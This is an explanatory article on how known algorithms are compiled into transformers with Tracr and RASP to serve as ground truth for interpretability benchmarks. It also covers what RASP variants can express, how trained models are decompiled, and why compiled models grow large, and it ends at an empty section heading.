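# Which algorithms can be planted in benchmark transformers, and how this biases the choice of tasks

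## How a known algorithm is put into a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each part of a neural network does and what algorithm the parts carry out together to produce the network's outputs. Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The algorithm inside a transformer is normally formed by training rather than written by a person. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the outputs are good. Researchers then try to work out what algorithm has formed, which can be an odd one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where the count starts again after a fixed maximum. The network used Fourier transforms where a person might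 use simple carries, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition (taking the network apart), description (proposing what each part does) and validation (testing whether the proposal is right). Planted circuits help with validation. A planted circuit is an algorithm that researchers have deliberately put into a network, so they know which parts carry it out and can compare an interpretability method's answer with the truth. Researchers cannot make this comparison on a natural model, which has learned only to do its task and has no algorithm imposed on it. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a transformer in real use.

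Researchers usually plant circuits with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs in a language called RASP into the weights of a working transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues presented it in *Tracr* (2023). They compare doing interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

### Why a known answer is needed

Correct outputs do not reveal the algorithm behind them. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) demonstrates this on a very small scale with two programs that detect the letter a followed by the letter b. One program tests for the pair with a single joint rule. The other checks separately whether the previous letter is a and whether the current letter is b, then combines the results. Tracr compiled both into transformers. The two programs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one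 to four letters made from a and b.

Looking inside the network supplies more evidence, but that evidence can also mislead. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false findings from research on neural networks. Its simplest example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones, so the network had learned nothing about films or sentiment. A basic classifier given the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) could still sort 300 sentences from film reviews into positive and negative with some success.

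Random networks are therefore a useful control for false positives, where a method reports structure that doesn't exist, but they can't be used to test whether a method identifies real structure correctly.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs of sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features in the hope that each one means something. They made artificial activations by mixing known features, with 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, and the best recovered 43%. On activations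 from a real language model, where the true features are unknown, autoencoders with parts frozen at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the standard measures, with an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90. The tests with known features did not use a transformer, but their lesson applies to transformers too. A method can score well on standard measures while getting most of the answer wrong, and researchers can only detect this if they know the right answer.

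Researchers have also evaluated automatic circuit-finding methods against circuits that people worked out by hand in natural models. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) objects that these circuits do not fully explain the model's behaviour, so they are not guaranteed to be the real ones. If an automatic method finds a different circuit, either one may be wrong.

### The parts of a transformer

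A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and usually single letters or digits in the small models discussed here. The model turns each token, together with its position in the sequence, into a list of numbers.

That list is the starting state of the residual stream. Each position in the sequence has its own list, and every later layer reads from it and adds its result to it, so earlier layers can pass information to later ones. The length of the list is the residual stream's number of dimensions.

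Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores every position it might draw on, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds a weighted average of content from those positions to the residual stream. If x is the residual stream, with one row per position, the weights are A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) and the head's output is A x W_OV. The matrix W_QK determines which positions the head draws on, and W_OV determines what it adds from them. Most language models also use a mask that stops a head from drawing on later tokens.

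A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the numbers at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A transformer alternates between layers of attention heads and MLP layers.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) so that each operation has a counterpart in the transformer architecture. A programmer can then think about an algorithm without handling matrices and still know that a transformer could carry it out.

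The basic object in RASP is the sequence operation (s-op), a function that takes the input sequence and returns another sequence of the same length. Two s-ops are built in. On the input "hello", `tokens` returns the five letters and `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. They correspond to what the residual stream holds before the first layer.

Elementwise operations change each entry of a sequence independently of the other positions. For example, `indices + 1` on "hi" gives 1, 2. An MLP layer performs these operations, and RASP allows almost any of them because a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function.

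Moving information between positions takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, which together act as one attention head. `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and produces a selector, a yes-or-no table that records which key positions meet some condition for each query position. For example, if the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3 and the condition is "key is less than query", the first row selects only the first key, the second row selects the first two, and the third row selects all three. `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row. With the values 10, 20, 30, this selector gives 10, 15, 20.

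If a row contains a single yes, the average is a copy of one value. RASP uses this to reverse a sequence. A selector links each position to the one equally far from the other end, and `aggregate` copies the token across.

The remaining operation, `selector_width`, counts the yeses in each row. If the selector links each position to all positions with the same token, `selector_width` returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 on "hello", because the letter l occurs twice.

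### A worked example

Lindner and colleagues use the program `frac_prevs` as their running example. At each position, it computes the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are the letter x.

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is elementwise and marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second builds a selector that links each position to itself and everything before it. The third averages the marks over the linked positions, which gives the fraction of those positions that hold an x. On the input x, a, c, x, the calculation runs as follows.

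| Index | Token | is_x | Indices selected | Average of is_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

The transformer that Tracr builds from this program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, and Lindner and colleagues can name each one. Six represent the possible tokens (the letters a, b, c and x, a padding marker and a beginning-of-sequence marker), and five represent the indices 0 to 4. One always holds 1, which the MLP layers use as a constant. These twelve make up the input, and the last two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start empty.

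The model has four layers. The first is an attention layer that does nothing but is included because the architecture has to begin with one. The MLP layer after it reads the token dimensions and writes a 1 into `is_x` at both positions that hold an x. The second attention layer selects and averages in one step and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into `frac_prevs`. The final MLP layer also does nothing, and the model reads its output from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

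An attention head uses scores and softmax rather than a yes-or-no table, so Tracr imitates the table by giving each selected position a score of 100 and every other position a score of 0. After softmax, the selected positions share practically all of the weight equally. At the letter c, positions 0, 1 and 2 each get about a third.

A row of a selector may contain no yes, but attention weights always add up to one. Every input to a compiled model therefore starts with a beginning-of-sequence marker, which the head attends to when a row is empty. The marker gets a score of 50, which gives it negligible attention when any other position is selected and nearly all the attention when none is.

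Because the model is built from a known algorithm, a tester knows its true circuit in advance. The circuit of the `frac_prevs` model consists of the first MLP layer, the second attention layer, and the connections linking them to the input, to each other and to the output. A circuit discovery method, which searches a network for the components responsible for a behaviour, should return those parts and leave out the two idle layers. Any other result is an error in the method.

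### From program to weights

Tracr reaches the finished weights in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph that starts from `tokens` and `indices`, ends at the output, and has a node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. With only the letters x and y and at most three tokens, `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1 and nothing else.
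3. It translates each node separately, elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on. The method is a rule of thumb and sometimes yields a model with more layers than necessary.
5. It builds the residual stream by giving every variable dimensions of its own, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network.
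6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices for a standard transformer, though one without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most real models include.

Tracr, a compiler built by DeepMind researchers, uses no training. According to its documentation, it computes the MLP weights directly from the theory of how such layers approximate functions.

Tracr stores variables in two ways. A categorical variable has a finite number of possible values, each with its own dimension, and Tracr puts a 1 in the dimension for the current value. The tokens and indices in `frac_prevs` are stored this way. Tracr stores a numerical variable, such as `is_x` or the final fraction, as a number in a single dimension. Averages over several positions must be stored as numerical variables.

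Attention can only average, so Tracr has to count indirectly. To compute a selector width w, it builds a head that always attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker as well as the selected positions. The head reads a 1 from the marker and a 0 from every other position, so its output is 1/(1 + w). The next MLP layer converts this to w. For either l in "hello", the head outputs 1/3, which the MLP layer converts to 2.

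### Other routes, and the collections of test models

Compilation is one of three ways to plant a circuit. The second is to train the algorithm in. Gupta and colleagues do this with Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), which pushes a new transformer to follow a given circuit and use nothing outside it. The third is to write weights directly into an existing model. Sah did this in *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), adding circuits for exact six-digit arithmetic to two pretrained language models without any training.

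Two collections supply most of the ready-made test models. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers. *InterpBench* (Gupta et al., 2024) contains 86 models, 85 of which implement circuits from Tracr. Both are still in use. Tan and colleagues, for example, extended InterpBench with eight models based on TracrBench programs.

Nearly everything in these collections began as a program that a person or a language model could write in RASP. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in RASP, since nobody can write one in any other programming language either. Yet people most want interpretability methods to explain systems of this kind. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. How much more that success can show depends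 on how closely the algorithms that researchers can plant resemble the ones that matter in large models.

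## Which algorithms the RASP language can express

Tracr can only plant algorithms written in RASP, so benchmarks made of compiled programs are limited to what the language can express. It is easy to confuse whether a function has a RASP program with whether any setting of a transformer's weights can compute it, or whether training on examples would produce a transformer that does. The answers can differ for the same task. For example, a three-line RASP program can determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and some transformers can do it, but training rarely produces one that does it reliably.

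Theorists usually study such questions through yes-or-no tasks. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of properly matched brackets. A transformer recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. Most theorems are about a single transformer or program that must be correct on inputs of every length.

### Three versions of RASP

The original RASP makes generous assumptions about transformers. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) lists three. A selector can test any condition on a pair of positions, whereas a real attention head computes its scores from dot products of query and key vectors. A RASP head splits its attention equally among the selected positions and gives the others exactly zero, which softmax can only approximate. An elementwise operation can be any computable function. Tracr handles only part of this language,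 since it restricts the conditions in selectors and only approximates the elementwise functions.

Boolean RASP is a much smaller language, whose programs can look things up but cannot average or count. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) defined it in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. Every variable is true or false at each position. An attention operation finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and copies a true or false value from there. If no position qualifies, it returns a default value.

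Boolean RASP can determine whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. This requires one attention operation, which finds the nearest earlier letter that is not an e, and an elementwise step for strings that end in a or b.

Yang and colleagues proved that Boolean RASP and masked hard-attention transformers without position information both recognise exactly the star-free languages. In these idealised transformers, each head puts all its attention on a single position, and a mask can restrict it to earlier or later positions. A language is star-free if it can be defined from single letters using only union, joining strings end to end, and complement (all strings not in a given set). The language (ab)\*, where the star means repeating ab any number of times, is star-free because it can also be defined without the star, as the strings that don't start with b,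 don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb. The language (aa)\*, strings of an even number of a's, is not star-free.

Yang and Chiang's version, C-RASP, has two kinds of values, yes-or-no answers and whole numbers. The only operation that moves information between positions counts how many positions, up to and including the current one, have a yes. A program can add, subtract and compare these counts. The following program, slightly condensed from theirs, checks whether brackets match.

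```
opens      = number of "(" so far
closes     = number of ")" so far
violation  = closes > opens
violations = number of violation so far
accept     = (violations == 0) and (opens == closes)
```

On the string `())(` it runs as follows.

| Position | Token | opens | closes | violation | violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |
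| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | no | 1 |

The string ends with two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because of the violation at position 3.

C-RASP compiles exactly into ordinary softmax transformers, with no maximum input length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the beginning-of-sequence marker and the first i tokens outputs a count divided by i + 1. Both sides of a comparison have the same divisor, so the division doesn't change the result.

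The three versions differ on simple tasks. The table covers the question about the last letter other than e, majority (whether at least half of the bits are ones) and parity (whether the number of ones is odd), each for inputs of any length.

| Version | How information moves between positions | Last letter | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RASP | Equal average over any selected positions | yes | yes | yes |
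| Boolean RASP | Copy from one position | yes | no | no |
| C-RASP | Count over all positions so far | no | yes | no |

### The circuit classes AC0 and TC0

Complexity theory provides another way to classify these languages. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that takes inputs of one fixed length, so a task needs a different circuit for each length. AC0 is the class of tasks that can be solved by circuits whose number of layers stays constant and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and the AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value. Transformers resemble both kinds of circuit because they have a fixed number of layers and process all positions in parallel.

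*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how the classes are related. The star-free languages are a strict subset of AC0, which is a strict subset of TC0. C-RASP is also a strict subset of TC0. It overlaps with AC0, but neither contains the other. Majority is in C-RASP but not in AC0. The question about the last letter other than e is star-free, and therefore in AC0, but no C-RASP program can answer it.

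Yang and colleagues showed that hard-attention transformers with a suitable form of position information recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0. (Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.) The position information lets these transformers recognise (aa)\*, for example, which they could not recognise without it.

Softmax transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length can compute only functions in TC0 in one pass, and perhaps not all of them. Softmax transformers can compute everything C-RASP can express, because every C-RASP program can be translated into one. The original RASP is not limited to TC0, since a program can count the ones in a string and then apply any computable test to the count.

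### Parity

In the original RASP, parity takes a count and an elementwise operation.

```
is_one = select(tokens, "1", ==)
ones = selector_width(is_one)
odd = ones % 2
```

With at most five tokens, `ones` has six possible values, so the last line is equivalent to a six-entry table that maps counts of 0, 2 and 4 to 0 and counts of 1, 3 and 5 to 1. Tracr compiles programs of this kind.

No single C-RASP program computes parity at every length. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that this holds even if programs can also use repeating patterns of positions and look back a fixed distance. For any fixed maximum length, a C-RASP program can compute parity by testing whether the count equals 1, 3, 5 and so on, but it needs more tests as the length grows. Yang and colleagues note that some softmax transformers compute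 parity, so this limit applies to C-RASP rather than to transformers in general.

Trained transformers do poorly on parity. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with many combinations of settings on strings of up to 50 bits. The model that did best on longer strings was right on 93.9% of strings in the training range, 67.5% at lengths 51–100 and 63.2% at lengths 101–150, where guessing would get about half. Altabaa and colleagues' models failed even on their training examples. They were trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, though only 256 such strings exist, and their accuracy on those examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues made every number of ones equally likely, while Altabaa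 and colleagues chose each bit independently, with 0 and 1 equally likely.

In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) give a reason not to rule out that natural models could learn a planted parity program. ALTA is a language and compiler modelled on RASP and Tracr, and they use it to write three parity programs. One counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd. The other two work along the string one position per layer and flip a bit at every 1. These two differ only in whether they locate the previous token by its absolute or its relative position.

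The team then trained transformers on parity from inputs and outputs alone. These models handled some strings longer than any in training, but failed when a string had more ones than any they had seen. A program that counts the ones and looks up the answer in a table would fail the same way if the table ended at the largest count in the training data. None of the models behaved like the bit-flipping program with relative positions, although some had enough layers to run it.

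A natural model may therefore learn something close to the parity program that Tracr compiles, at least within a limited range, though making the same errors does not prove that the two use the same mechanism. The mismatch is clearer for the bit-flipping programs, which compile into transformers that make no errors but which ordinary training did not produce. A benchmark that included one would test interpretability methods on an algorithm that, on this evidence, natural models do not learn.

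### Why every bounded task has a program

RASP can express any function, including parity, on strings with a finite alphabet and a maximum length. There are only finitely many such strings, so a table can list the correct output for each. A RASP program can use one selector per index to copy the token at that index to every position, then look up the whole string in the table with a single elementwise operation.

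Tracr always works with a maximum input length, so in principle RASP can express any task up to that length with a lookup table. The useful questions are which mechanism the program uses and how large it is. A table for strings of exactly 10 bits needs 1,024 rows, and one for 50 bits needs about a million billion, far more than a compiler can build. If the output depends only on the number of 1s, a program can count them and use a table of just 51 rows for 50 bits. Theorists rule out the trivial lookup-table solution by requiring one program, or one transformer of fixed size, that works at all lengths.

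Two versions of RASP that express the same functions can also differ in how large their programs must be. Altabaa and colleagues studied a family of retrieval tasks of size m, in which a query has to find the matching key. One softmax head solves the task with a width proportional to m. The size of any C-RASP program for it must grow at least as fast as 2^m/m, which is above 50,000 for m = 20, ignoring a constant factor. This is because C-RASP always counts over the whole string so far and cannot pick out positions by their content. The original RASP avoids this growth because its selectors can compare keys with queries directly.

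### Graded attention

`aggregate` always weights the selected positions equally, but a trained head can give 70% of its attention to one position, 20% to another and 10% to a third. RASP has no operation for unequal weighting, although a program can sometimes get the same result in more steps.

Huang et al. (2026) decompiled a sorting model that has such a head. Given the numbers 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model writes 4, 9, 10, 15. After the model writes a number, the head gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than it and lower scores to those further above it. The MLP layer then picks the number with the most attention. A programmer working with yes-or-no selectors would more likely count how many numbers are smaller than each one and use that count as its position in the output. Both methods sort correctly, so a benchmark with the second method planted in it would include sorting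 but not the algorithm this model uses.

Graded attention may not expand the set of functions that programs can compute. The same study defines a dialect, D-RASP, which uses softmax in place of yes-or-no selection. D-RASP programs can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs if they use no position information, round their values to a fixed number of bits and keep to attention scores of a certain form. However, the C-RASP version may be enormously larger, as the retrieval example shows.

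Softmax attention is also not known to cover everything that yes-or-no attention can do. Yang and Chiang point out that nobody knows whether softmax transformers can simulate exact equal averaging over selected positions at every input length.

### Loops and step-by-step output

A RASP program has a fixed number of steps, whereas many familiar algorithms repeat a step until they are finished. ALTA supports such loops by compiling to a transformer that applies the same layer as many times as the input requires. If the number of repetitions has a limit, an ordinary transformer with as many identical layers as that limit can do the same.

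ALTA also lets programmers write elementwise steps as a list of if-then rules that covers only the combinations of values that matter, whereas Tracr builds a table of all combinations.

These two features make longer algorithms feasible. Shaw and colleagues wrote an addition program that needs N + 2 layers for numbers of N digits, and the compiled model correctly added every tested pair of numbers, which had up to 50 digits each. They also wrote a program for SCAN, a test in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program first parses the command into a tree and then reads the actions off the tree. Its variables have more than 10^60 possible combinations of values, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions in its MLP layers.

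The SCAN program solves every example, using up to 512 layers. Transformers that the team trained in the ordinary way, with up to 512 layers in total, generalised poorly to SCAN's test examples. As with parity, the compiler can produce a step-by-step algorithm that training did not find. ALTA is still a language for exact algorithms, with little support for numerical calculation and none for probabilistic outputs.

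Language models can also repeat steps by writing out intermediate results (a chain of thought) and reading them back when producing the next token. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) added this ability to C-RASP in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. The extended C-RASP can compute parity, and it can recognise any language that a computer program can recognise, provided that the order of the letters does not matter. The proof uses C-RASP's counting to simulate a counter machine, a simple computer whose only memory is a few whole numbers.

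When order does matter, the extended language still fails on some simple tasks, such as recognising palindromes. Jiang and colleagues showed that adding information about the relative positions of tokens removes this limit and makes the system Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Tracr's models produce their whole output in a single pass and lack this extra power.

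### Turning trained transformers back into programs

Whether transformers form RASP-like algorithms through ordinary training is an empirical question. In 2026, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers in the ordinary way and tried to decompile them into RASP programs.

Their method first translates the whole network into D-RASP, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the residual stream. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, the rescaling step that Tracr leaves out. The resulting program can be far too long to read. A model with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, and a model with four such layers becomes 16,201,616 lines.

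The second stage shortens the program by removing every part that has little effect on the output and replacing the remaining matrices, where possible, with simple operations such as "key equals query". The team counted a decompilation as successful if the shortened program matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

The models were trained on inputs of length up to 50 and tested on inputs of length up to 150. Eleven tasks were algorithmic, including sorting, copying, counting up from one number to another, and finding the most frequent letter. Another 17 were formal languages, in which the model had to list every token that could legally come next.

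| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Best model worked on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

For every success in the table, the task's best model worked on longer inputs. The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

Some of the recovered programs are very short. For finding the most frequent letter, the 56-line and the 16-million-line translations both shrank to the same three lines, which tally the letters and choose the largest share. For copying a string without repeated tokens, the program records the previous token at each position. It then finds the position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in large language models. For matched brackets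 nested at most four deep, the program compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, much like the C-RASP program above.

The result also held when the team trained ten models from different random starting points for each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had worked. For majority and for the most frequent letter, all ten models yielded the same program. For counting, the team could decompile only one of the ten. The link between decompilability and good performance on the longest inputs is strong, but it has exceptions. Two models trained on three interleaved majority problems could be decompiled, although no model in that batch worked well on the longest inputs.

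A model may have a short program even if decompilation fails. For five formal languages, the models worked on longer inputs but could not be decompiled, in each case because they relied on layer normalisation in a way that the method cannot handle. Of six models that were nearly perfect on training lengths but failed on longer inputs, three could be decompiled once the program only had to match the model up to length 50.

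Small natural models form tallies, bracket counters and induction heads when trained on a single task that calls for them, and this is the best evidence that some planted algorithms are realistic. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

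### Predicting what transformers learn

A theory that predicted which algorithms training produces would help benchmark designers choose tasks, and C-RASP is a promising candidate. Huang and colleagues (2024) tested an extended form of it, with position information, on 8 algorithmic tasks and the same 17 formal languages. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers worked on longer inputs in exactly the cases where a program existed.

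One of the four languages without a program is an exception in the 2026 study. It is the question about the last letter other than e, written with the digits 0, 1 and 2, and a one-layer model in the later study made no errors on it up to length 150.

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues made a wider comparison, testing seven theories on 19 tasks. Four of the theories each use one class described above (the star-free languages, AC0, TC0 or C-RASP) and predict that tasks in that class are easy. MPC treats positions as computers that exchange messages in rounds, with no limit on what each one can compute alone. BAPO limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of an input to the later part. Sensitivity is the only theory about learning, and it predicts that a task is difficult when the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer grows in proportion to the input's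 length.

The team ran three experiments. In the first, it trained and tested four-layer transformers on inputs of the same size, up to 256. In the second, it trained models on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. In the third, it gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if at least one model passed a 90% threshold at the largest size. The table shows how many predictions were correct. Its last row is a baseline that labels every task hard.

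| Theory | Same sizes | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

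Among the theories that cover all the tasks, C-RASP did best in every column. It beat the yardstick for small transformers, but for language models the yardstick beat all seven theories, because those models passed only two tasks.

C-RASP's most telling mistake concerns the induction head, which finds the latest earlier copy of the current token and returns the token that followed it. The version of C-RASP in this test has no position information and cannot express even one such step, yet small transformers learned the task, and 5 of the 27 combinations extended it to longer inputs. Chaining two steps worked only at the smallest size, and chaining three never worked, although these tasks are easy according to every other theory that covers them.

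Several failures came from training rather than from what transformers can compute. Small models could learn to check whether a graph contains a given connection when they received feedback on every connection, but not when they received feedback only on the final answer. Whether a natural model forms an algorithm thus depends partly on its training, which no version of RASP describes.

Results from small models did not carry over to large ones either. The large language models failed at the majority task and at looking up an item by its index on long inputs, although small transformers had learned both. They passed the test on graph connections, which the small transformers had failed. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks.

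## What the compiler can build: discrete variables and short sequences

Tracr has to turn every operation into weight matrices of a fixed size, so it accepts only part of RASP and the user has to set the vocabulary and maximum sequence length in advance. As an example in Tracr's documentation, Lindner and colleagues compile a program that reverses a sequence, with a vocabulary of three tokens and a maximum length of five.

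Tracr works out its lists of possible values from these two settings. A selector width, for example, can be any whole number from 0 to the maximum length. For an elementwise operation, Tracr applies the function to every value on the input's list, or to every pair of values if the operation combines two variables.

This is safe but wasteful, since some of the pairs never occur. Suppose a program counts the opening and closing brackets in strings of up to 10 characters and then combines the two counts. Each count can be anything from 0 to 10, so Tracr handles 121 pairs, although only the 66 that add up to 10 or less can occur.

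Tracr needs such lists for numerical variables too. When an MLP layer computes a function of a number, its first matrix sorts the number into buckets placed around the listed values, and its second matrix gives the output for each bucket.

### What Tracr leaves out of RASP

The two ways of storing a variable, categorical and numerical, support different operations.

| Operation | What Tracr accepts |
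|---|---|
| Selector | Categorical keys and queries only |
| Copying a value from another position | Categorical variables, if each row of the selector picks out one position |
| Averaging over positions | Numerical variables with the values 0 and 1 |
| Function of one variable | Any function, for both kinds of variable |
| Function of two variables | Any function of two categorical variables, but only weighted sums of two numerical ones |

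Selectors need categorical variables because of how a head computes its scores. If the query and key are both categorical, stored as one-hot vectors (a single 1 among zeros), the matrix W_QK can be a table with a 1 for every pair of values that meets the condition, so any condition works. If they are numbers stored in single dimensions, the score for a given query rises or falls steadily with the key, so the largest or smallest key always scores highest. The head then can't pick out a key in the middle, as a test for equality requires.

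Copying a categorical value fails when a head attends to several positions with different values. If it attends equally to an a and a b, it writes 0.5 into each token's dimension, and the result is not the code for any token. Tracr cannot always detect this when it compiles a program, so the compiled model may give wrong answers without warning.

Tracr's rule on averages is stricter than RASP's. The program `frac_prevs` satisfies it because `is_x` is always 0 or 1, but Tracr does not allow a program to directly average numbers such as 10, 20 and 30. A programmer can still get that average by computing the fraction of positions that hold each possible number, multiplying each fraction by its number and adding the products.

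These rules affected how Thurnherr and Scheurer built TracrBench. They asked language models to write many of its programs, and their prompt advised using `aggregate` to move elements but not to average them. They also ran every program through Tracr's validator and compared the compiled transformer with the program on 1,000 inputs. These precautions protect the benchmark against silent errors, but they also steer its programs towards moving and counting.

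The restrictions rarely make a task impossible. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had described, although they had to rewrite a few of the programs. Researchers still work within these restrictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, describes compiled RASP programs with categorical variables, yes-or-no attention and separate dimensions for each variable.

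### How size grows with vocabulary and length

These rules usually make the model larger, because every variable keeps its own dimensions through all layers. As in the `frac_prevs` model, the input alone takes one dimension for each token in the vocabulary, one for each position, and three more for the two special markers and the constant 1.

Functions of two categorical variables are far more expensive. Tracr gives the MLP layer one hidden unit (a number that the layer computes between its two matrices) for every pair of values. Write x_i for the dimension that holds a 1 when the first variable has value i, and y_j for the dimension that does the same for value j of the second variable. The hidden unit for the pair is

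hidden_ij = max(0, x_i + y_j − 1).

Suppose a program has to recognise an a followed by a b, and an earlier head has copied the previous letter to the current position. With two letters in the vocabulary, the layer needs four hidden units, one for each ordered pair. If the previous letter is a and the current one is b, the unit for "a, b" computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The units for "a, a" and "b, b" each compute 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the unit for "b, a" computes −1, which the layer replaces with 0. Exactly one unit is active, and the second matrix maps that unit to the program's answer.

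GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and handles up to 1,024 positions. The table shows what Tracr would need for inputs of this size and for a small benchmark task.

| | 10 tokens, 10 positions | 50,257 tokens, 1,024 positions | Actual size of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream dimensions for the input | 23 | 51,284 | 768 |
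| Hidden units for a lookup on two tokens | 100 | about 2.5 billion | 3,072 per layer |
| Hidden units to find the opposite position when reversing | 110 | about 1 million | 3,072 per layer |

A single lookup on two tokens would thus need more than 800,000 times as many hidden units as a whole MLP layer of GPT-2 small. A function of three variables needs even more. Tracr builds it from functions of two variables, and if the intermediate variable has to encode both of its inputs, a vocabulary of 10 already requires 1,000 units.

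The last row of the table comes from the program that reverses a sequence. The program subtracts the current index from the length, and with categorical variables this subtraction is a lookup on two variables. A careful programmer could use far fewer units by converting both to numerical variables, subtracting them and converting the result back. Rewriting the program would not reduce the number of dimensions the input needs, though. The 1,024 one-hot positions alone would not fit into the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

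Large categorical variables also seem to make programs harder to learn. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers under constraints that let them convert each model into a program. These models use one-hot codes for tokens and positions too. When they enlarged the vocabulary and the maximum length, the constrained models fell behind standard transformers in accuracy, with a gap of over 50% in the hardest setting. The team attributed some of the decline on longer sequences to the difficulty of training such models.

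Benchmark designers keep inputs short to limit the size of the compiled models. Thurnherr and Scheurer compiled the TracrBench models for inputs of at most 10 tokens. The largest still has 2.7 million parameters, even though it carries out only one simple algorithm.

### Counting and numerical precision

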